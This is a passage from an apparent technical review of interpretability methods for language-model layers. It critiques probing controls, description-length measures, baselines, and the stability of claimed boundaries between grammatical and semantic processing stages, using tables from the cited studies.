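The remaining difficulty is deciding what the information is accessible to. A step in a linear probe's curve shouldn't be read as the point where the rest of the model gains access to a property. A defender of linear probes can say that the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so linearly usable information is roughly what the model itself can use. But the next layer's MLP is a small neural network, which could apply the same-sign rule without needing the product as an input.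 Hewitt and colleagues recommend choosing V, the set of allowed probes, for reasons outside the theory, as a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores a property. Under this reply, a boundary exists only relative to a set of probes. A researcher can say that topic becomes linearly decodable at layer 8, but not that the model first represents topic there.

Researchers still distinguish the information a representation contains from the information a probe can use. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) measures usable information because raw mutual information cannot rank the layers of a deterministic model. Usable information peaked at layer 28 in a 4-billion-parameter model and at layer 18 in an 8-billion-parameter model. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports its results relative to the kind of network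 that reads the representation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A more practical objection is that a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the hidden state encodes. In a part-of-speech task, a probe could learn that "table" is usually a noun by memorising which vectors belong to "table", even if the hidden state identified the word but encoded nothing else about its grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how easily probes can memorise in this way. They assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keep that tag wherever the word occurs, so "table" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

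Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only a tenth of a point better on the real task but much better at memorising random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

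Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two contextual layers, which sit above its word vectors. Earlier studies had found that the lower layer encodes parts of speech better. The table gives linear-probe scores, including those for a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. The control accuracies can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
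|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Parts of speech belong at layer 1 if judged by accuracy but at layer 2 if judged by selectivity. Using selectivity can therefore change where a curve peaks as well as its height, because control accuracy varies with depth.

The reversal occurs because control accuracy falls by 6.0 points from layer 1 to layer 2, while real accuracy falls by 0.6. Layer 2's whole advantage in selectivity therefore comes from being worse for memorising words. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there. This plausibly explains why layer 1 scores higher, but it doesn't make layer 2 a better representation of grammar. They also state that layer 2 is more selective for every probe, both for parts of speech and for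 finding the word that each word depends on. However, in their figures for the second task, the simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2.

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation because it is part of knowing a language. They also note that a lookup table with no trained parameters would solve the control task about as well as anything could. A related problem appears in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the study suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on word identity, which hidden states contain, so control accuracy measures the representation as well as the probe.

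The same complication affects recent models. Li and Subramani ran control tasks on the models in which word identity fades with depth. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6 in most languages, but selectivity for a word's dictionary form was close to zero, even in the early layers, where accuracy was high. Like the control task, predicting the dictionary form is close to looking up a label for each word, and Li and Subramani call the result perhaps unsurprising. If selectivity stays near zero while accuracy drops steeply, control accuracy must drop almost as steeply. The apparent shift from word identity to other content is then much less visible in the selectivity curve.

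For many semantic tasks, no equivalent control exists. A probe can reuse memorised word labels on a test set because the same words occur again. Whole sentences rarely recur, so memorising a random topic for each training text doesn't help a probe on new texts. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is unclear how to extend them to sentences. For sentences, Belinkov describes control datasets, in which the property has the same value in every example used to train the original model. A probe can sometimes predict the property anyway, so the model can pick up information that its training task never required.

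### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Selectivity compares two accuracies, and accuracy doesn't measure how hard it is to learn the labels from the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring this difficulty directly, as the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If the hidden states have a clear relation to the labels, a probe can learn it from a few examples and compress the remaining labels.

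In the online version of the code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without compression. Both of them then train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block:

length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. A label takes 1 bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, and about 0.15 bits if the probability is 90%.

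Take 800 invented examples with two labels, sent in blocks that end at examples 100, 200, 400 and 800. Probes on two layers end up equally good but learn at different speeds:

| Block | Labels | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 800 | 290 bits | 410 bits |

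Without compression, the labels would take 800 bits. Probes trained on 400 examples would score about the same on both layers in an ordinary test, but the labels take 120 fewer bits to encode with layer A because a probe learns the pattern there from fewer examples.

For part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, the online code took 173 thousand bits at layer 0, 96 thousand at layer 1 and 115 thousand at layer 2. Layer 1 is therefore best by description length, as it is by accuracy but not by selectivity. Description length also separates the layers more clearly. The accuracies of layers 1 and 2 were so close that their order depended on the random seed, but the order of the code lengths did not. Description length has another advantage at layer 0, where the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The random tags still took 302 thousand bits to encode, compared with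 173 thousand for the real ones.

For parts of speech, then, the correction changes the height and spacing of the curve but leaves the peak at the same layer as accuracy does. For other tasks, it can move the peak. Of the seven edge-probing tasks Voita and Titov tested, entity types and relations between phrases had their highest accuracy at layer 2. A second version of the code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, was shortest for both at layer 1. The online code was shortest at layer 2, but only narrowly, with 26 against 27 thousand bits for entity types and 8.6 against 8.8 thousand for relations. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse on every task, but this holds for only one of their two codes. Differences this small are not enough to decide where a model stores meaning, whichever code one prefers.

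### Untrained networks and other baselines

Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Probes on this network score higher than probes on the word vectors alone, since even random weights mix the surrounding words into each vector. The last column gives the share of the rise in probe score from layer 0 to layer 1 that remains with random weights.

| Task | Layer 0 | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Share without training |
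|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Entity types | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |
| Relation between two phrases | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% |

The relation task has the steepest rise in the table, almost 20 points in one layer. More than two thirds of that rise comes from giving the probe access to context, which requires no learned knowledge of meaning, though a researcher might well report a semantic boundary there.

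Subtracting an untrained network's scores can change the layer where a property's score peaks only if the untrained scores vary across layers. In ELMo, the random network performs almost identically at the two contextual layers, so the subtraction lowers the curve and shrinks the step at layer 1 but doesn't change the order of those two layers. In BERT, the random-weight scores vary with depth, and the subtraction does move peaks, as it did for object number in Jawahar and colleagues' results.

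*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* extends the idea with networks that keep one property of the trained weights and randomise everything else. These networks help identify which aspect of training a score depends on, whereas a fully random network shows only that training matters in some way.

Other baselines don't use the probed model and give a single score to compare with every layer. Subtracting this constant can't change which layer scores highest, but it can change where the signal seems to begin, and it can show that the probe scores reflect something else. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) illustrates the first possibility. Probes on a model with 70 billion parameters identified prompts on which its responses derailed. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from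 layer 36 to layer 76. Every layer from 4 onward beat probes trained on shuffled labels, so the signal could seem to begin at layer 4. But a probe on a much smaller model that had never produced the responses reached 0.72, because the prompts differed in how ambiguous they were. Compared with that baseline, the large model adds little until around layer 20.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) provides the more damaging case. McGovern and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 models to find passages in Augustine's sermons that parallel each other in style and meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores in the smallest model were about 0.73 to 0.75 in layers 0 to 2, rose above 0.90 from layer 8 and peaked at 0.93 to 0.94 around layers 8 and 9. A baseline that used only the distance between two passages scored 0.98, since parallel passages usually stand close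 together. The paper concludes that the signal is mainly about position, although the curve looks like a sophisticated kind of meaning emerging halfway up the network. Correcting for probe size would not have revealed this, because the problem lies in the dataset.

### Removing what the word itself gives away

Subtracting the layer-0 score from every layer's score can also hide information that a layer adds. Suppose a word's identity determines the part of speech of 90 tokens in 100, and a higher layer encodes the tags of only the other 10. A probe on that layer would score far below a probe on the word vectors, so the subtraction would give a negative result even though the layer encodes the tags that the word vectors lack.

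Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing handles this case by giving the probe both vectors. One probe receives the layer-0 vector joined to the hidden state, and another receives the layer-0 vector joined to zeros:

conditional score = Perf([layer 0; layer ℓ]) − Perf([layer 0; zeros])

Perf is the probe's performance, here its negative loss in bits. In the example, the first probe can get all 100 tokens right and the second only 90, so the layer's score reflects the 10 it contributes. Conditional probing always compares a layer with the word itself, whereas Kunz and Kuhlmann's gains compare neighbouring layers.

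This correction can change the shape of the curve. Subtracting the baseline makes part-of-speech information in RoBERTa seem to decay in the later layers, but conditional probing shows that only the part already available in the word embedding decays. The part that depends on context remains usable much deeper in the network. Conditioning also makes the differences between layers smaller for grammatical links between words, but it changes nothing for entity types and sentiment.

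After simple subtraction, layer 1 of ELMo has 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech and layer 2 has 0.16. With conditional probing, the values are 0.22 and 0.20. The smaller gap partly supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity distorts the comparison between layers. But layer 1 stays ahead, so conditional probing does not reproduce the reversed ranking they found using selectivity.

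These results matter for the stage view because one argument for a handover from grammar to meaning is that grammatical properties become less decodable in higher layers. If the decline in part-of-speech scores is really a decline in information about word identity, grammar and meaning overlap in the upper layers, and a boundary between them is harder to defend. However, usable information still differs between layers under conditional probing, and the entity and sentiment curves don't change, so the results don't show that layers are indistinguishable.

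### What these critics still accept from probing

Critics of probing differ in how much of it they would keep. Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in hidden states "nonsensical" under their definition of information, since the amount of syntactic information is known in advance. But they acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, though they don't attempt this themselves. Usable information and description length are two such definitions, and the values of both differ between layers.

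Belinkov's survey argues that absolute claims about how well a representation captures a property are hard to justify, but that with proper controls a researcher can make relative claims, for example that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. Several studies have found that larger probes score higher but rank representations in the same order as smaller ones. This gives some support to comparisons between layers, although Belinkov notes that ranking by selectivity can reverse the order. Testing whether the model uses a property requires a different kind of experiment, such as removing the property from the hidden states and checking whether the output changes.

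Recent work mostly follows this advice on location. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) argues that choosing the best-scoring layer confuses where a model stores a concept with where a probe can best recover it. The best-scoring layer may be the one where the test sentences differ most in their wording. The paper proposes tracking the direction that represents a concept from layer to layer and extracting the concept once that direction has settled. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens the model had yet to write. The prediction error dropped mainly across the middle third of the network and then levelled off, whereas an earlier study had found layers 8 to 15 most informative. The 2026 paper treats the location as dependent on the set-up because its sweep covered only one model and linear probes.

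Control tasks also remain standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of AI models, presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's success reflects the representation. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The ELMo results show that this interpretation is too generous for comparisons between layers, because selectivity also rises when words become harder to recognise.

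A rough ordering of layers can still be useful even if nobody can say exactly where meaning begins. Belinkov describes a question-answering system whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately and whose higher layers process them together. Its designers drew on evidence, partly from probes, that lower layers handle local relationships and higher layers handle global ones. They needed the lower layers to work with little exchange between the two texts, which can be true whether the change in the higher layers is abrupt or gradual.

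## Whether a boundary stays in place when the data or the measure changes

If a network switches from one kind of processing to another at a particular layer, researchers should find the switch at about the same layer when they use other texts or another measure. If meaning builds up gradually, there is no such switch, and the layer where a measure seems to change fastest will depend largely on noise and the choice of method. Critics of probing also expect the location to move, because they think it depends on the probe.

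The boundaries in Zhang and Dong's first study hardly moved when the data changed, but those in their follow-up with Xu moved far.

### Eight models and their bootstrap intervals

Zhang and colleagues studied four Llama and four Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 3,631 paragraphs of Wikipedia text through each model and computed three signals for every pair of neighbouring layers:

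- Geometry: one minus the CKA (centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two layers arrange the same texts).
- Probes: the relative change in the average F1 score on seven probing tasks.
- Attention: how much the layers' attention patterns differ.

The probes were small neural networks that predicted parts of speech, entity types, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, clause depth, a sentence's position in its paragraph, and word length as a stand-in for word frequency. Only entity types and semantic roles are semantic in the usual sense, so a peak in this signal would be weak evidence about meaning even if it were stable.

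Zhang and colleagues weighted the geometry signal by 1.0, the probe signal by 0.8 and the attention signal by 0.6, then added them. They counted a peak as a boundary if it stood out by more than 0.3 and was at least three layers from the next one. They used 1,000 bootstrap resamples to estimate how much the boundary locations depend on the data. They found exactly two peaks in every model.

| Model | Layers | First boundary | 95% interval | Second boundary | 95% interval |
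|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 | 2–24 | 23 | 8–30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 15 | 3–29 | 28 | 11–37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 | 2–24 | 26 | 9–30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 | 3–62 | 55 | 16–76 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 | 3–23 | 12 | 9–30 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 | 2–2 | 9 | 6–8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 | 2–21 | 24 | 9–26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 | 3–36 | 28 | 12–45 |

In seven of the eight models, the intervals are 17 to 60 layers wide. In Llama-2-7B, either boundary could fall at any layer from 8 to 24.

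Only Qwen1.5-14B has narrow intervals, but its second boundary, at layer 9, falls outside its interval of 6 to 8. The first boundary of Qwen1.5-7B, at layer 2, is also outside its interval. In both cases the resampled data almost never reproduced the full-data location, which suggests that resampling shifts the boundary in one direction as well as scattering it.

### Two boundaries from a straight line

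A rule that picks the two largest jumps will find two boundaries in any noisy curve. Suppose the true probe accuracy in a 12-layer model rises by 2 percentage points per layer, from 60% at layer 1 to 82% at layer 12. A researcher measures it on three samples of sentences, with a random error of at most 1.1 points in each score. The table shows the measured gains in percentage points.

| Sample | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 | Two largest |
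|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 6–7, 9–10 |
| B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1–2, 8–9 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 3–4, 10–11 |

Each sample gives three "stages", but the middle one covers layers 7 to 9 in sample A, 2 to 8 in sample B and 4 to 10 in sample C. There are 55 ways to place the two boundaries among the 11 steps, so two samples would rarely agree on both by chance.

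Now suppose the true curve jumps by 6 points between layers 5 and 6 and is otherwise the same. With the same errors, the rule picks that step first in all three samples, with gains of 5.5, 6.5 and 5.3. The second pick still depends on noise and changes from sample to sample. A rule that must return two boundaries can therefore report a real one and a spurious one, and only repeating the measurement can show which is which.

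A better rule can return no boundary. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) looks for sudden changes during training rather than between layers, using a method that can apply a penalty for each breakpoint, so that a breakpoint is kept only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. It puts datasets without a significant change in a separate category. With a suitable penalty, the method would find no boundary in most samples from the straight line above.

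Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule than taking the two largest jumps, since a peak has to pass a threshold. But the resampled locations look much like random ones. The table compares the bootstrap intervals with the 95% ranges for two layers picked at random, constrained only to be at least three layers apart.

| Model | First boundary: random | First boundary: bootstrap | Second boundary: random | Second boundary: bootstrap |
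|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 1–21 | 2–21 | 7–27 | 9–26 |
| Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | 1–24 | 2–24 | 8–31 | 8–30 |
| Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | 1–31 | 3–29 | 9–39 | 11–37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | 1–38 | 3–36 | 10–47 | 12–45 |
| Llama-3-70B (80 layers) | 1–65 | 3–62 | 15–79 | 16–76 |

The bootstrap intervals are only slightly narrower, and a peak can't easily fall on the first or last layer anyway. In these models, the resamples provide almost no information about where the boundaries are.

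The strongest counter-evidence is that the Llama models have similar boundaries. The first lies between 31 and 41% of depth and the second between 69 and 81%. Boundaries picked at random for four models would seldom be this close together, so the curves from the full data probably share some feature, and the bootstrap may exaggerate the noise. The Qwen models show no such similarity, with first boundaries from 5 to 25% of depth and second boundaries from 23 to 86%. Their standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.73 for the first boundary and 0.47 for the second, compared with about 0.71 and 0.35 for random picks.

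### What a diffuse boundary still claims

Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to "physically diffuse" transitions rather than a failure of the method. If they are right, Llama-3-70B has two boundaries, but each spreads over much of the network.

This confuses the width of a transition with uncertainty about its position. Suppose a probe's accuracy follows an S-curve that rises over 20 layers, with its midpoint at layer 16. With precise scores, a researcher can locate the midpoint to within a layer or so, however slow the rise is. More test data would narrow the interval around the midpoint without changing the transition's width. An interval of 59 layers means the midpoint is unknown, but doesn't measure the transition's width.

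The reading also conflicts with the study's own definition of a boundary as a depth where the rate of information compression jumps, because a spread-out transition has no jump.

A diffuse boundary can still be a meaningful claim. It says that change is faster in one stretch of layers than on either side of it, and that this stretch has a centre. Without a centre, "diffuse boundary" is just another name for a slope. Several results would favour a real but diffuse boundary:

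- The interval for the centre shrinks as the number of texts grows.
- Two halves of the data, analysed separately, give the same centre.
- A curve with a faster stretch predicts unseen scores better than one with a constant rate, as in the test of a step against a slope.
- The same procedure rarely finds boundaries in simulated curves that have none.

*HalluSAE* (2026), which aims to detect false statements by language models, comes closer to this standard. In a 42-layer model, it uses each layer's energy score to mark layers 23 to 35 as a transition zone. All 13 layers fell inside the zone in at least 99.8% of 1,000 resamples, so a transition can cover many layers and still have stable edges. The upper edge is harder to interpret because scores in the zone don't differ significantly from those in layers 36 to 41 (p = 0.34). The evidence fits a single change at about layer 23, followed by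 a plateau.

### Where each signal puts the boundaries

Zhang and colleagues argue that a real boundary should produce a peak in all three of their signals at the same layer. They also report the boundaries that each signal gives alone:

| Model | First: geometry, probes, attention | First: combined | Second: geometry, probes, attention | Second: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6, 4, 10 | 10 | 19, 23, 15 | 23 |
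| Llama-2-13B | 3, 15, 4 | 15 | 7, 28, 21 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6, 12, 5 | 13 | 19, 26, 22 | 26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3, 3, 4 | 28 | 77, 55, 28 | 55 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 2, 12, 9 | 2 | 28, 25, 11 | 12 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 2, 9, 3 | 2 | 9, 11, 10 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3, 7, 4 | 7 | 23, 9, 7 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4, 8, 5 | 4 | 40, 28, 36 | 28 |

The boundary locations found from geometry, probes and attention differ on average by about 6 layers for the first boundary and 16 for the second. In Llama-3-70B, the second boundary is at layer 77 based on geometry, 55 based on probes and 28 based on attention.

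All three signals place the first boundary of Llama-3-70B at layer 3 or 4, the closest agreement in the table, but the combined curve places it at layer 28, where the attention signal has its second boundary. In Qwen1.5-7B, the probes place the first boundary at layer 12, which is the second boundary on the combined curve. The labels "first" and "second" can therefore refer to different events in the same model.

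Zhang and colleagues say that geometry agrees with the combined result on the first boundary in six of eight models. The two boundary layers are identical in only three models and within four layers of each other in five.

A more modest interpretation is that the signals respond to different events, so their peaks needn't coincide. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) take this approach in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*. For 31 models and 30 tasks, they measured how far the main directions of the hidden states turn from layer to layer, how many of each text's nearest neighbours stay the same, and how closely each layer resembles the last layer. They keep the three measures separate because the underlying changes can happen at different layers, and they note that the results also depend on how the inputs are sampled and pooled. This is a sensible way to describe a network, but it means dropping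 the idea that several measures confirm one boundary.

### Detected boundaries against random ones

Zhang and colleagues also compared their boundaries with 20 random placements. For each set of boundaries, they added noise to the hidden states in one stage at a time and measured five properties of the text the model then wrote, including coherence, variety of words and grammatical errors. The table gives the total change in the text, and the last column gives the gap between the detected boundaries and the random average, in standard deviations.

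| Model | Detected boundaries | Random boundaries, mean ± standard deviation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.17 | 1.71 ± 1.18 | +1.23 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.26 | 5.34 ± 5.75 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.64 ± 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.70 | 2.23 ± 1.39 | +0.34 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.87 | 1.77 ± 1.87 | +0.06 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.06 | 1.31 ± 1.04 | +1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 1.65 ± 3.83 | −0.22 |
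| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.67 | 1.88 ± 0.88 | +0.89 |

The test gave p = 1.00 for all eight models. Zhang and colleagues say that 20 trials were too few to reliably detect a real difference, and that the importance of the boundaries remains unconfirmed.

The p-values of 1.00 probably come from an error, or from a correction for multiple tests that raised every value to its maximum. In a one-sided test, p = 1.00 would mean that every random placement changed the text at least as much as the detected boundaries did. This is impossible for Llama-2-7B, where the random placements average 1.71 and the detected boundaries give 3.17. The detected boundaries score above the random average in five of the eight models. Low power cannot explain the p-values, because they would still vary between 0 and 1.

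More trials wouldn't help much either. They would estimate the distribution of results for random boundaries more precisely, but the detected boundaries would stay in about the same place within it. In Qwen1.5-7B they are close to the middle, so a large share of random placements would still do more damage. Only Qwen1.5-14B looks unusual, and with eight models one such result could easily be chance. It also has the narrowest intervals, which is at least consistent with a real boundary there.

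This uncertainty also affects claims that depend on the boundaries. Zhang and colleagues report that noise in the local stage does 493 times more damage per layer in Llama-2-13B than in Qwen2.5-14B. But the local stage has 14 layers in Llama and only 3 in Qwen, and the interval for the end of the Qwen stage runs from layer 3 to layer 36, so a different resample could make that stage ten times as long.

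They also predicted that the stages would take up 20, 40 and 40% of the layers. The averages over the eight models are close, at 23.6, 38.4 and 38.0%. They acknowledge that this agreement is an artefact of averaging, because Qwen1.5 has very long global stages and Qwen2.5 has very long intermediate ones, so the deviations cancel out.

### Rules that build in a stable answer

Some studies find stable boundaries, but the method itself can produce that stability. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a map at each layer that predicts the model's next token from the hidden state. They measured how much the directions of each map's largest corrections overlap between neighbouring layers. In eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, the overlap rises, stays nearly level and then falls. They divided this curve into three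 phases, which cover on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers.

The breakpoints hardly moved when the number of directions changed. But the rule for placing them splits the network in the middle and, in each half, picks the layer where the overlap curve lies farthest from a straight line between the half's endpoints. It therefore always finds one breakpoint in each half, even on a perfectly smooth parabola, where it would put them at 25 and 75% of depth. The stable breakpoints show that the curve has a stable shape, which could be a smooth arch.

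A stretched arch is a harder explanation for one of their results. In the Qwen2.5 models, the last phase has the same number of layers whatever the model's depth, whereas a stretched arch would make that phase longer in deeper models. This suggests a real change near the end of the network, where the model prepares its next token. The constant length also conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found a last stage of 4 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 20 in Qwen2.5-14B.

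In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) used questions in several languages. They expected the hidden states for the same question in different languages, such as English and Hindi, to grow more similar as the model moves from words to concepts. They place the first boundary at the first inflection point of this similarity curve. They place the next where neighbouring layers become nearly identical, with a similarity above 0.94, which they interpret as the end of active reasoning.

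The first boundary is at layer 2 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct for all four datasets of logic and maths problems, and at layer 3 in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. But the rule puts this boundary at the first change of bend, which comes early in almost any noisy curve. In the straight-line example, it would come at layer 4 in samples A and B and at layer 3 in sample C, although the underlying line has no bend. Shao and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random draws, so their curves are probably much less noisy, and the early change may be real. However, agreement across datasets is weak evidence when the rule tends to put the boundary in the first few layers.

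The table compares the results for Llama-3-8B. Shao and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions.

| Method | First boundary | Second boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 6 | 19 |
| Probes | 12 | 26 |
| Attention | 5 | 22 |
| All three combined | 13 | 26 |
| Shao and colleagues | 2 | 20 or 22, depending on the dataset |

### Sentences, tokens and training runs

Changing the input can move an apparent boundary even when the method stays the same. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the results of Jawahar and colleagues. They ranked the tasks from surface to syntactic to semantic and compared this order with each task's best layer. The rank correlation was 0.60, but it fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks, so those tasks account for most of the order.

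Niu and colleagues then built GridLoc, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token and each layer. Its weights vary by sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues had used one set of layer weights for all sentences. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the ten SentEval tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random seeds (random starting points for the probe) and recording 30 rounds of training for each.

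The most heavily weighted layer varied in several ways:

- Between sentences, its standard deviation was at least one layer in six of the ten tasks, and 2.4 layers for verb tense.
- Between seeds, the spread on the task with swapped neighbouring words was 2.2 layers for one seed and 0.8 for another. One seed often favoured layer 12, and the other did not.
- During training, the average weights in one run on the replaced-word task did not settle until about round 15.

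The weights on tokens were much steadier. The probe focused on the verb or its ending for verb tense and on the object noun for object number, usually at every layer. The one exception was the syntax tree depth task.

The layer weights are probably unstable because neighbouring layers are similar. A probe performs almost as well with one as with another, so the random seed can determine which gets more weight. The wrong token, however, may lack information the probe needs. The varying weights are a reason not to treat a heavily weighted layer as the place where a property is located, but they don't show that BERT stores tense in a different layer for each sentence.

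In newer models, the best layer still depends on which tokens the probe reads. *STONIC* (2026) trained probes on the values that language models express. For one target, the median best relative depth across 20 instruction-tuned models was 0.71 when the probe read the end of the prompt and 0.41 when it read the average over the tokens of the model's decision. For another target, the median fell from 0.94 to 0, probably because the words of the decision alone reveal the label.

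Changing the dataset can have a smaller effect. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) reports "substantial variation" in the best layer across question-answering datasets, but the three peaks it names are all 13 to 15 layers from the end. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between hidden states resemble distances in a tree. In Qwen2.5-7B, the values in the early layers varied by dataset, but those in the middle layers formed a plateau on every dataset. Some patterns across layers are therefore stable across texts, though this one concerns geometry and doesn't show what the layers encode.

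### Words of different classes

In Niu and colleagues' tree-depth task, the probe relied on different words at different layers. On average, prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Prepositions and nouns were therefore most useful about four layers apart, a third of the network, even though parts of speech all belong to the same linguistic level. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) similarly found, in Dutch and multilingual BERT models, that information about parts of speech is more spread out across layers than the best layer suggests.

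*Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) found larger differences without training a probe. Aoyama and Schneider masked each of 55,590 words in a collection of online reviews, one at a time. At each layer of BERT-base, they passed the hidden state directly to BERT's output step and checked whether it predicted the masked word. They calculated the expected layer as Tenney and colleagues had.

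| Word class | Expected layer for the right word | Expected layer for the right word class |
|---|---|---|
| Particles ("to", "not") | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Prepositions | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Pronouns | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Nouns | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Proper nouns | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| All words | 5.2 | 3.7 |

Particles and proper nouns are about six layers apart, half the depth of BERT-base, while predicting a word's class and predicting the word itself are only 1.5 layers apart. A researcher who tested word-class prediction on a text full of names, and exact-word prediction on a text full of particles, would find grammar in later layers than meaning.

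Aoyama and Schneider suggest that classes with few members are easier to predict early. This is consistent with their results for words in fixed expressions, where fewer candidates fit and BERT usually predicted the right word at a lower layer. Pronouns don't fit as well, since English has few of them but BERT predicts them late. In a review that says a realtor's knowledge "made us feel secure", "us" became the top guess only at layer 11.

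BERT's output step is designed to read only the last layer, so predictions from lower layers probably understate what those layers hold. This could make every word class appear to become predictable later than it does, but it's less clear why the delay would be six layers longer for names than for particles. If different classes become predictable in jumps at different layers, the shape of the averaged curve depends on the mix of words in the test set.

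### Boundaries that fine-tuning creates

A boundary can also move when the model changes, for example through fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a particular task. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (another 12-layer model) on six tasks. They then trained linear probes to predict parts of speech, phrase boundaries and semantic tags, which label words by meaning.

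After fine-tuning, BERT's probe scores generally stayed at their original level up to layer 9 and then fell on some tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the scores began to fall around layer 5, with the largest drops exceeding 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Before fine-tuning, the information being probed was distributed across the network. A researcher who probed only the fine-tuned RoBERTa might therefore report a boundary near layer 5 that the pretrained model lacks.

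The scores on semantic tags followed the same pattern. The upper layers therefore seem to lose general information about both the grammar and the meaning of words and to specialise in the new task, rather than to shift from grammar to meaning.

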